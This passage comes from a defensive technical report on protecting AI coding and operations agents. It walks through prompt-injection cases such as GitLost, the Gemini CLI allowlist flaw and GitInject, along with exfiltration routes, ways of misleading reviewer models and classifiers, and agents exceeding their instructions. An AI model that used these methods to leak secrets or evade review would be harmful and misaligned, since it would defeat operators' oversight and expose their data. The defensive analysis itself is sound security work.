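The proxy also refuses a host name that resolves only to local addresses, including the address of the cloud metadata service. Cloud providers run this service to give each server information about itself, often including temporary credentials. An agent that can contact it may get cloud access that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic's check covers host names but not numerical addresses, which the operator has to control through the list of allowed destinations.

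An attacker can still send data to an allowed site and collect it there, as Meged did with Hugging Face's download counts. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain too broad to allow safely, but many operations agents need GitHub for their work. The proxy also doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name the program supplies. A malicious program may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one.

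Before Codex allows a connection, it looks up the destination's address and blocks it if it is private, but the address can change between the check and the connection. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises operators who expect hostile DNS servers to also enforce limits at a lower level.

File and network restrictions depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out every key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access may be able to change the system to regain network access.

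### One task in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines these measures with staged writes, in which the agent proposes a change and a separate component checks and applies it. The agent therefore needs no credential for making changes. Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to investigate each new bug report and post a comment about the likely cause. With the default protections, the task goes as follows.

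1. The maintainer describes the task in ordinary language and lists the agent's tools, the sites it may contact and the changes it may propose. A compiler turns this into a workflow file. In strict mode, it rejects any write permission for the agent.
2. Somebody opens an issue. One job checks whether that person may start the workflow, and another cleans up the text of the issue.
3. The runner starts trusted containers for a firewall, a model proxy and an MCP gateway. The firewall software sets the network rules, gives up its right to change them and then starts the agent in a container of its own.
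4. The agent sends its requests for the model to the proxy, which adds the key.
5. To read the issue or search the code, the agent calls the MCP gateway. The gateway forwards the call to GitHub's MCP server, which runs in another container and holds the GitHub token. The server offers only the tools on the maintainer's list.
6. The agent asks to post a comment. A program checks the format of the request and saves it to a file, and nothing changes on GitHub.
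7. When the agent has finished, another program removes known secrets from the saved files. A separate job then passes the files to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This agent can't write to the repository and returns only a pass or a fail.
8. If the result is a pass, a job with permission to write to issues checks the proposed comment against the maintainer's limits, removes links to unapproved sites and posts it. Unless the maintainer has chosen otherwise, the job can comment only on the issue that started the run.

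If the person who wrote the issue gains complete control of the agent in step 5, they can run programs in its container, read the repository, use the model and propose a comment. They can't copy the model's key or push code, because the container doesn't hold the credentials for either. They also can't post on other issues or exceed the limit on comments. The Gemini workflow that Aikido tested had no such barrier protecting its credentials.

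Most of this design's protection comes from the separation between jobs, and the checks on content are weaker. The program in step 7 looks for exact copies of known secrets, so it would miss a secret that the agent had encoded, as Copilot did in Guan's attack. The second AI agent reads text that the attacker influenced, so the attacker may be able to mislead it too. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still propose content that looks legitimate but is inappropriate. In the example, a false explanation of the bug could pass both checks even if they worked as intended.

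GitHub's claim that the agent never sees the tokens and "cannot leak them" does not hold for every workflow. According to GitHub's FAQ, an author can pass credentials to the agent's tools, give the agent's job write permission, add other jobs or turn off the firewall. The October 2026 specification also allows the agent to have a read-only token, which is of little use on a public repository but gives access to the source code of a private one.

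### GitLost

The security company Noma tested this system from the outside and found a leak it called GitLost. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

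Noma opened a public issue that looked like a request from the head of sales. The agent followed it and posted the README file of a private repository in a public comment. GitHub had protections against this, but Noma tried different wordings until one got past them. The agent started only after somebody assigned the issue, although Noma says an attacker only had to open one and wait.

None of the barriers between the containers failed. The agent read a repository it had permission to read and proposed a comment, which was the one change the workflow allowed. It didn't steal a token or write to GitHub directly. The MCP gateway kept the token secret but still returned the private text the token gave access to.

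The mistake was to let a workflow that read issues from strangers both access private repositories and post public comments. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* calls the workflow misconfigured and notes that GitHub's guidance recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible. A workflow can access other repositories only if the operator supplies a token. GitLost is therefore a weakness in how people can use the system, but it doesn't show that every GitHub Agentic Workflow exposes private code.

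A harness could prevent this leak by recording that a run has read a private repository and then refusing to post anything from that run in public, whatever the text contains. Noma says the flaw can't be fixed in code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, which may be true of the model's willingness to follow instructions but isn't true of this leak. In March, GitHub announced plans for rules that take into account whether a repository is public or private. Blocking all public posts after a run reads a private repository would also prevent some useful work, such as answering a public question with harmless information from that repository.

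Noma's recommendations need no new software. They include restricting the agent's permissions and limiting what it can disclose publicly, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). A workflow that answers public issues in one repository rarely needs to read all the others.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

A developer's machine usually has no separate job to hold the credentials, so the agent's own sandbox matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI built their local sandboxes on similar operating system features but chose different defaults.

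| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | Off until the user or an administrator turns it on | On |
| Network access for commands | No allowed domains at first; a new one needs approval | Off |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
| Protection of secrets | The operator lists the files and variables to hide | The operator can block reading of chosen files; the cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts |
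| Native Windows | No sandbox | A Windows sandbox |
| Leaving the sandbox | The agent can ask to repeat a failed command outside it | The agent can ask for approval to leave it |

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the tools that read files and fetch web pages, or MCP servers on the same machine. The file tool follows separate permission rules, so it may still be able to read a file that the operator has hidden from shell commands. Microsoft found a gap of this kind in Claude Code Action. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

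The defaults also leave gaps when the sandbox is enabled. Commands can read most files on the computer, including those that contain credentials. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the user has turned on a setting that makes Claude Code stop instead. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should turn on this setting.

Codex has safer defaults for commands, but turning on network access removes most of the benefit. Commands can then contact any site unless the operator also turns on a separate feature that restricts them to an approved list. OpenAI lets its own staff's agents contact expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

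For tools outside the shell, Codex relies partly on each tool's own description, and always asks for approval before a call that the description marks as destructive. This works when tool authors are honest and careful, but a mislabeled tool could do damage without triggering the rule.

The cloud version of Codex protects secrets better than either local sandbox. Setup scripts can use secrets and the network to install what the project needs, but OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, the network connection before the agent starts. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore finds no configured secrets to steal. A malicious package could still steal the secrets during setup. Tasks that need a password after setup, such as testing against a real database, won't work.

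In both Codex and Claude Code, the agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox. A person can review the request, but each product also has a mode in which another model does. Codex safely blocks the action if this reviewer fails or times out, but an attacker may still be able to persuade a reviewing model to approve a request. Claude Code has a strict setting that stops the agent from retrying commands outside the sandbox, and operators who want the sandbox to hold against a hijacked agent should use it. Commands that the operator has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

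Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, examined how Codex enforces its limits and found strong isolation on both macOS and Linux. Willison did not try to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI has since changed the main component on Linux, so the analysis is only partly current.

### What isolation costs

GitHub describes a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility" in giving agents no secrets, but does not report how many tasks fail or take longer as a result. Anthropic's list of known problems is more informative because it shows which tools stop working in Claude Code's sandbox, many of which are standard in DevOps.

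Docker doesn't work in the sandbox. On macOS, Terraform, which manages cloud infrastructure, and the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to verify secure connections. Most database clients and plain SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote server, can't connect even to an approved host because they don't use the proxy. An agent that manages servers would run into these limits constantly, though one that edits code may rarely do so.

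A tool that the operator excludes from the sandbox runs with all of the user's access. The agent can sometimes use such a tool to get around the remaining limits. For example, Docker Compose follows instructions in a project file that the agent can edit. An operator who excludes enough tools to manage servers may be left with a sandbox that covers only harmless commands. It would be better to run such an agent and all its tools in a separate virtual machine with narrow credentials, so that the tools work normally but can reach little.

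Egress limits create a different problem, because each project needs packages and documentation from its own set of sites, and somebody has to keep the list of allowed sites up to date. If the list is too short, builds fail, and a frustrated developer may allow everything. In automatic mode, Claude Code reduces this work by letting the agent request access to hosts for the duration of a single command, and a classifier reviews each request. However, this again makes the boundary depend on a model.

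### A restriction that Gemini CLI ignored

A limit on an agent gives no protection if the harness doesn't enforce it. Google recommended that workflows for sorting public issues give Gemini CLI a strict list of permitted commands. But earlier versions ignored the details of this list when running in a mode that lets the agent work without asking for approval. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, explains that even if an operator permitted only one harmless command, the agent could run any command. An attacker could then use prompt injection to take over the runner.

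This was the flaw behind Novee's attack on Gemini CLI's own repository. Help Net Security reports that Meged used the configuration Google's documentation recommended for pipelines with untrusted input. The operators had therefore made the right choice, and anyone reviewing their settings would have seen a restricted agent.

Google's advisory also covers a second flaw. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. If the folder contained a stranger's pull request, those settings could make the runner execute the stranger's code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) specifies that the code ran on the host before the sandbox started. The sandbox couldn't contain code that had already run, so a harness has to decide which settings to trust before it reads any of them.

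Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists CVE-2026-12537 and Google's advisory as one entry, but the description under the CVE number mentions only the settings flaw. An operator who read only that description could wrongly conclude that a workflow for sorting issues was safe because it never opens a stranger's files, when the ignored command list affected that kind of workflow. The advisory credits both Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security without specifying who found which flaw.

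Google fixed both problems in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI, released in April 2026. The tool's GitHub action normally downloads the latest version, so many projects received the fix automatically. Projects that had pinned a version, which security advice often recommends to avoid malicious updates, had to update it themselves. Google also warned that some workflows might now fail without an error message because they relied on commands that their own allowlists didn't permit.

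Operators can look for such failures by testing each limit. Anthropic's documentation includes short tests that the user asks Claude to run, so that they go through the sandbox. To test a command list, the operator could ask the agent to run a harmless command that isn't on the list. To test a firewall, the operator could ask the agent to contact a test site that the firewall should block. These tests are worth repeating after every update, since a new version of the harness can interpret an old setting differently.

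### A deployment agent and the Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two forbids giving an agent all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Designers can apply the rule before writing any code. The GitLost workflow had all three, so designers could have caught the problem by applying the rule.

However, some agents need all three. For example, an agent that monitors a new release and decides whether to keep it or return to the previous version has to read logs that contain strangers' text, access the production system, and change what runs there. It can't judge the release without the logs, and it can only give advice if the operator removes its ability to act.

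One solution is to split the work between an agent and an ordinary program. The agent, which has no deployment credential, reads the logs and returns a decision. The program runs in a separate job, checks the decision and uses the credential to carry it out. Neither part breaks the rule, since the agent can't change production and the program doesn't interpret the logs. But the system as a whole still has all three properties, because a stranger's text can influence a decision that changes production.

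How much this split helps depends on what the agent is allowed to output. If it can answer only "keep" or "go back", an attacker who controls it can still cause an unnecessary rollback to the old version or prevent a necessary one. Both can do harm. The old version may have a known flaw, and downgrading a service to such a version was one of the attacker's goals in the AIOpsDoom tests. The program can reduce this risk by refusing versions with known flaws and allowing only one rollback per release.

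The program's checks are much harder to get right if the agent can propose any change to the server's configuration. The program can check that the file has a valid format and leaves certain settings alone, but it can't reliably recognise a harmful change in a valid file. The attacker then has almost as much influence as before. GitHub lets an operator require a person's approval before the job with write access starts, which may be the only reasonable choice for changes this broad.

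The two parts must also be separate in practice, unlike the two Codex runs in OpenAI's workflow for duplicate issues, which shared a folder. For the deployment agent, the two jobs must run on separate machines, share no cache and pass nothing between them except the short answer.

Following the rule doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that reads untrusted logs and sensitive data but can't act can still give engineers a false diagnosis. The properties are also easy to miscount, because a shared cache can give an agent an indirect route to secrets, as it did in Cline's issue workflow.

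## Filtering what the agent reads

Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can do, but a stranger's text still reaches the model and can lead it to a false diagnosis. An operator can also control which text the model reads.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes input filters from defences that train the model or confine the agent. An input filter removes, rewrites or marks parts of the prompt before the model reads it, without changing the model or its tools.

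Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that input filters generally rely on what a model has learned, so they give no firm guarantee. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text, and it works only if the marks affect how the model treats that text. Other filters have to recognise an attack. Pandey and Bhujang tested one that replaces suspicious phrases in log fields with a placeholder, but a false diagnosis may contain no such phrases.

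A filter can avoid this problem by removing text based on its source rather than its content. Rewording the attack then doesn't help the attacker. But the filter has to cover every place where strangers' text can arrive, and it removes useful text along with harmful text.

### How AIOpsShield cleans telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues, whose AIOpsDoom attack planted false diagnoses in logs, also built AIOpsShield, a filter of this kind. It runs a setup step for each application before the agent goes live, then works as follows.

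1. A crawler lists the places where the application accepts input. The defender, who can read the source code, adds any that the crawler missed.
2. A program sends the application many malformed requests with a unique marker text in the fields that a visitor can change.
3. AIOpsShield collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including encoded copies. A stranger can write to any field where the marker turns up.
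4. It builds a template for each kind of entry that contains the marker. The template separates the fixed parts of the entry from the parts that vary. If the entry has a strict format, an ordinary program can derive the template. For looser messages, a language model writes a search pattern from five copies of the entry with random text in place of the marker, and a program checks that the pattern matches them all.
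5. It gives each varying part a label, such as "username", and records which parts contained the marker.
6. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces strangers' text with neutral names.

In one attack, a failed login recorded a user name that claimed to explain the errors and offer a solution. After filtering, the agent read only that "User#12" was not registered. The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still notice if one user caused all the errors. The original records stay unchanged for engineers.

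The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and every one failed.

This is good evidence that replacing the text works, but weaker evidence that the filter finds all the text it should replace. AIOpsShield looks for vulnerable fields with the same crawler and request program that AIOpsDoom uses to attack them, so the repeated attacks were unlikely to reach a field that the preparation had missed. An attacker with a different tool might find such a field, and text placed there would reach the agent unchanged because AIOpsShield changes only entries that match a template. A new release of the application can also add log messages that no template will cover until the operator repeats the preparation.

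Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage here because they can read the source code and attackers usually can't. This is true of a company's own web application, but less true of a router, whose manufacturer may not share the code with the people who operate it.

### When the agent needs the text

AIOpsShield also assumes that an agent can find faults without reading what users typed. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks with no attack, running a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 with it.

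The result offers limited reassurance because the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor types. The agent also failed all three tasks that asked it to analyse a fault, in every run, with or without the filter, so the test couldn't show whether the filter makes analysis harder.

Some faults do depend on users' text. A shop might crash whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, or a page might fail in one version of a browser. With the filter on, the agent could see that every error involved the same browser label, but not which browser it was. An engineer could look that up in the original records, and the delay may be acceptable for a rare fault.

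The filter works less well for security work. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to also work on agents that investigate intrusions, and these agents often need to read the attacker's request as evidence.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a change at an earlier stage. It requires, among other things, that telemetry meant for AI agents keep outside text structurally separate from everything else. The program that writes a log entry can identify which parts came from a visitor, so it could record this directly and nobody would have to work it out later with marker text. Existing software would need changes to do this, and the separation protects the agent only if something then keeps the outside text away from the model.

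### Filtering by author

On a code host, a filter can screen text by its author, either when an event tries to start the agent or later, when the agent fetches content.

GitHub's *Example*, a sample workflow for maintaining a repository, checks who wrote an issue, comment or pull request before the agent starts. GitHub records each author's association with the project, such as owner or collaborator, and skips the run if that association isn't on the workflow's list.

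This check isn't enough if a trusted person starts the agent on a page that strangers have also written on. For example, a maintainer might ask for a summary of an issue with 20 comments from strangers. GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore has a separate filter for content. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes its levels of trust. From highest to lowest, they are merged pull requests and code on the default branch; content from owners, members and collaborators; content from other contributors; content from users with no history; and anything from a blocked user.

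The operator chooses a minimum level. According to GitHub, when the agent calls one of GitHub's tools, the MCP gateway deletes everything below that level from the result before the model receives it, and logs what it deleted. The gateway checks only the results of tool calls, so an operator still needs the earlier check for text that a workflow copies directly into the prompt.

Text from a trusted author is not always safe. A trusted developer may paste in an error report that a stranger wrote, or lose control of an account. GitHub also counts everything in a private repository as approved, so setting the minimum to "approved" would not stop an insider who plants instructions there, as the attacker did in the Azure DevOps case.

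The larger problem is that the filter blocks text that many projects want the agent to handle. An agent that sorts public bug reports is of little use if it can read only the reports that maintainers wrote.

### GitInject's comparison of defences

Isbarov and colleagues measured what several defences prevent and how they affect ordinary reviews. Under each defence, they ran the nine GitInject attacks that arrive through pull requests and five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting a vulnerability, finding missing tests and noticing outdated documentation. They ran each attack and task five times.

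| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Checkout step doesn't store its token | 6 | 5 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, high model fees |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 | 4 | Four manipulated reviews, high model fees |
| Delete Markdown (.md) files from the checkout | 3 | 4 | Two attacks in the pull request's description, high model fees |
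| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything, though the agent can't merge the change itself |
| The token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 | One manipulated review, high model fees |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Nothing in this set |
| Those three measures and the author filter | 0 | 3 | Nothing in this set |

Isbarov and colleagues recommend the token setting first, because it takes one line and caused no problems in their tests. It removes the copy of the job token that the checkout step otherwise leaves in the local Git settings. It does not protect keys stored elsewhere, such as the Gemini key, which the attack took from the harness's own process. All five ordinary tasks were reviews, so the tests would not have shown whether the setting breaks workflows that need the stored token to push code.

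Deleting Markdown files stops config-file injection through CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, but it also removes legitimate documentation that the agent may have to review. Restoring the project's own copies of the instruction files would remove only the attacker's changes and keep the maintainers' guidance. Anthropic's action already does this for some of its other configuration files, according to OSV.

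Any list of files to delete or restore can go out of date, because the vendor decides which files the harness trusts and a new version can add more. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as attack routes, but a filter for Markdown would miss them. A filter on incoming pull requests also can't remove a malicious instruction file that a maintainer has already merged.

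The author filter scored perfectly because all nine attacks came from people outside the trusted list. The table also understates how much legitimate work the filter can block. The filter refuses to run the agent for outsiders, yet four of the five ordinary tasks still succeeded, so most of those pull requests presumably came from accounts it accepted. A project that receives most of its contributions from strangers would lose automatic review for most of its contributions.

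Only the author filter stops the attack that runs up model fees, because the attack only needs the agent to read a very long description, and GitHub allows up to 65,536 characters. A workflow could reject descriptions that are too long before it calls the model, though this would also block some large, legitimate contributions.

### Why reviews stay open to manipulation

Protecting the token stopped three of the nine attacks and removing tools stopped four, but neither affected any of the four manipulated reviews. Those attacks succeed when the reviewer leaves a flaw out of its report, which it can do without taking a secret, running a command or having special access.

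Deleting the instruction files stopped three of the four attacks. The remaining one relies on the false audit notice in the pull request's description. An operator could hide the description from the reviewing model, but it would then not know what the change is supposed to do and might miss that the code does something else.

Code can also contain false claims. In GitInject's example, a comment described an unsafe comparison as safe. A filter could delete comments before the review, but that would hide disagreements between comments and code that a reviewer should notice. A log entry can still describe the fault after a filter removes the visitor's text, but in a pull request the stranger's text is what the agent has to review. Filtering can therefore remove instructions falsely attributed to the maintainers, but not the contributor's influence on the review.

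### Information-flow control and CaMeL

Some agents need text written by strangers to do their work, so a filter cannot safely delete it. Information-flow control lets an agent use this text but restricts what the text can influence. The system labels each piece of data with its origin and who may read it, keeps the labels as the agent combines data, and checks them before the agent acts.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) applies this idea to language models. It builds on a design by Willison that divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarize last night's failed builds and post the summary to the team's channel.

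1. A privileged model reads the engineer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the build logs, has them summarised and posts the result. It has not seen the logs.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the logs and stores them in a variable, which the privileged model can't read.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the logs and returns a summary. The interpreter stores this in another variable.
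4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. The summary inherits the labels of the logs.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules. If the rules allow the team to read the logs, it posts the summary.

An attacker who plants text in a build log can make the summary false, but can't add a step that deploys software, because the program already exists and contains no such step. This holds however persuasive the text is, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

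Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a related system from Microsoft called FIDES, and give exact rules for combining labels. If people A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only the people on both lists may read a report that draws on both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. An operator can then forbid the agent from taking important actions based on untrusted data, or from sending data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The second rule would have stopped the GitLost leak.

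Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. With the rules off, FIDES still hid text in variables, but 21 attacks succeeded because the agent could choose to open a variable and read the attacker's text.

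With GPT-4o and no attack under way, the protection reduced the average share of tasks completed across the four settings from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

CaMeL reduces task success less for newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, such as finding the sensors relevant to an overheating compressor. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

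The strongest models also have less to gain from CaMeL on a fixed set of attacks. In a separate test without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the main benefit of CaMeL is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so it should also hold against an attacker who keeps revising the text.

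### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents working together to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent's privileged model never read it, but the program that model wrote pasted the summary into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted instructions and also emailed the data to the attacker.

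Operations systems often use one agent to diagnose a fault and another to repair it. Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

The labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies information that CaMeL's tracking misses. Suppose a program sets a server's status to "healthy" and changes it only if an untrusted log contains an error. If the log contains none, CaMeL keeps the label "trusted", even though the status depends on the log. Better label tracking in the interpreter could correct this fault. The paper also points out that such systems often relax their guarantees deliberately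 to remain usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely.

### Whether it suits fault diagnosis

In CaMeL, the privileged model has to plan before it sees the data. This works when the steps are the same whatever the data contains, as in the build summary. In diagnosis, the next step depends on what the last one found. An engineer who finds that the database is refusing connections will check different things next from one who finds a full disk.

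Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues found with CaMeL came from committing to a plan too early. In some equipment tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. The program that had called the agent continued without detecting the substitution. An ordinary agent could have read the answer and tried something else.

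A plan can include branches, and FIDES also lets the planning model learn a little about the hidden text. The planning model can ask a quarantined model a question whose answer must be "yes", "no", or a choice from a short list. A one-word answer is too short to contain an attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes or no unlikely to cause an injection, and suggest that operators may let it influence important actions.

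That is reasonable for their example, in which the agent checks whether an email asks for a meeting. In operations, one wrong answer can do more damage, as with the deployment agent that can answer only "keep" or "go back". A short list of possible causes also leaves out unexpected faults, which are the ones that most need an open-ended investigation.

Pasquini and colleagues likewise argue that defences based on fixed policies or expected behaviour don't transfer easily to incident response. The objection is strong for diagnosis but weaker for the repair that follows, because operators can often list the permitted repairs in advance and say what must happen before each one.

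Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks rules of this kind before the agent runs any tool. It converts the planned program into a model of all the paths the program could take, and a standard verification tool searches them for a violation. One of their examples concerns disconnecting a computer from the network after a security alert, which requires approval from the incident response team:

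Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation))

If some path disconnects the computer without approval, CaMeLoT rejects the plan and describes that path to the privileged model, which can then add the missing step. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also can't verify that the alert was real, so a plan to disconnect a healthy computer passes as long as it includes the approval.

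An operator could use different defences for diagnosis and repair. During diagnosis, replacing strangers' text in the telemetry leaves the agent free to follow the evidence, and Pasquini and colleagues have tested this defence against attacks on diagnostic agents. During repair, information-flow control can limit the agent to a few planned actions and keep a stranger's text from adding others. The tests of CaMeL and FIDES used office tasks and questions about equipment, so it is still unknown how well they would work on an agent that repairs a live service.

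## Human approval, logging and recovery

Even with filters and information-flow control, a program can't settle some questions, such as whether a proposed repair fits the fault, so operators usually leave these to a person. If software outside the agent enforces the approval step, an action that needs approval can't run until somebody agrees to it. That person may still misunderstand the request, and the agent may have done harm before asking.

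### Approving a run, a command or a change

| What the person approves | What this can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| That the agent may run | An attack in text that the person reads and recognises | Hidden text, and text that the agent fetches later |
| A single command | A visibly dangerous command | Commands that the harness approves automatically, ordinary-looking commands that start something else, and false conclusions |
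| A finished change | Harmful code or settings, before they take effect | Theft during the run, and a harmful change that looks like a normal repair |

Approving a run gives the least protection, because the agent hasn't acted yet and the person can judge only what it will read. In the Copilot attack, somebody assigned the issue to the agent without seeing the instructions hidden in it. Once the run starts, the agent has its usual credentials and tools, so they are as exposed as they would be without the approval step.

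GitHub's approval setting for forks has a narrower purpose. GitHub says the approvals exist "to prevent compute abuse", which means outsiders using the project's machines for their own work. A maintainer with write access can approve a waiting run, and GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days. Runs triggered by `pull_request_target` start without this approval, so a project that uses that trigger needs a separate approval rule on the job itself.

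If an agent needs approval for each command, a careful developer would probably refuse one that prints every environment variable. But the setup command in 0DIN's demonstration would have looked like a normal installation step. Command approval also doesn't cover actions the harness allows by default, such as the page downloads Meged used to leak a key through Hugging Face. In a pipeline, there is usually nobody present to approve commands.

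A finished change is easier to judge because the reviewer can examine all of it before it takes effect. The agent that added an attacker's script to a documentation page had only proposed the change, so a maintainer could still have refused to merge it. The same review would have come too late in the Copilot attack, because the stolen credentials were already in a pull request that the attacker could read. To prevent a leak, a person has to approve the agent's output before outsiders can see it.

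It must also be impossible to make the change without approval. Cline required approval for production releases, but anyone with a publishing token could get around it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that one approval can also lead to several executions when an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash. The harness therefore has to count how often it has used each approval and keep the count where the agent can't change it.

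### How carefully people review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 97% for permission requests, and that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

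An experiment in the second article is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most of the commands people approve are probably safe. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

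The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own systems. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a long series of small approvals. It is weaker evidence about an engineer who reviews one production change a day and has time to investigate it. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with larger decisions, but the testers may have rejected those plans for reasons unrelated to security.

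Users also start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks turned off, which avoids approval requests altogether. Anthropic's 2025 security documentation made users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them, but the company's later figures show that many don't do this reliably.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most risky actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so instructions planted in a log or web page can't reach it directly. It can still misjudge what the user wanted. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as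 approved by the user.

Tests with deliberate attacks are more relevant to hijacking. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks. In another outside test of 72 injection scenarios, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without the classifier, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps.

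These results come from a company promoting its own product. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. An operator can let a classifier or sandbox handle routine commands and ask a person to approve only the few actions that could do serious damage.

### When a harmful repair looks ordinary

Even an attentive reviewer can approve the wrong repair. In the AIOpsDoom run that ended in a web server upgrade, an engineer who checked the version number in the agent's explanation would have found it correct. No one reviewed the proposals in that study, so its 90% success rate doesn't measure how often an approval step would have stopped the attack.

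The reviewer needs evidence not written by the agent, because an attacker who controls the agent's diagnosis also influences its explanation. For the web server, the reviewer needs the original log entries, with the parts written by visitors marked, and a list of package sources that the company already trusts. For code, the reviewer needs the changed lines rather than the agent's summary of them, which was incomplete in NVIDIA's demonstration.

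### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies included the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US National Security Agency. The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It treats agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity, with the same emphasis on narrow permissions, monitoring and preparation for incidents.

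Under the guidance, designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval. The agent must not decide this, which is sensible because a hijacked agent could classify its own action as harmless. The guidance recommends approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Operators should classify actions by their likely impact and by how easy they are to reverse.

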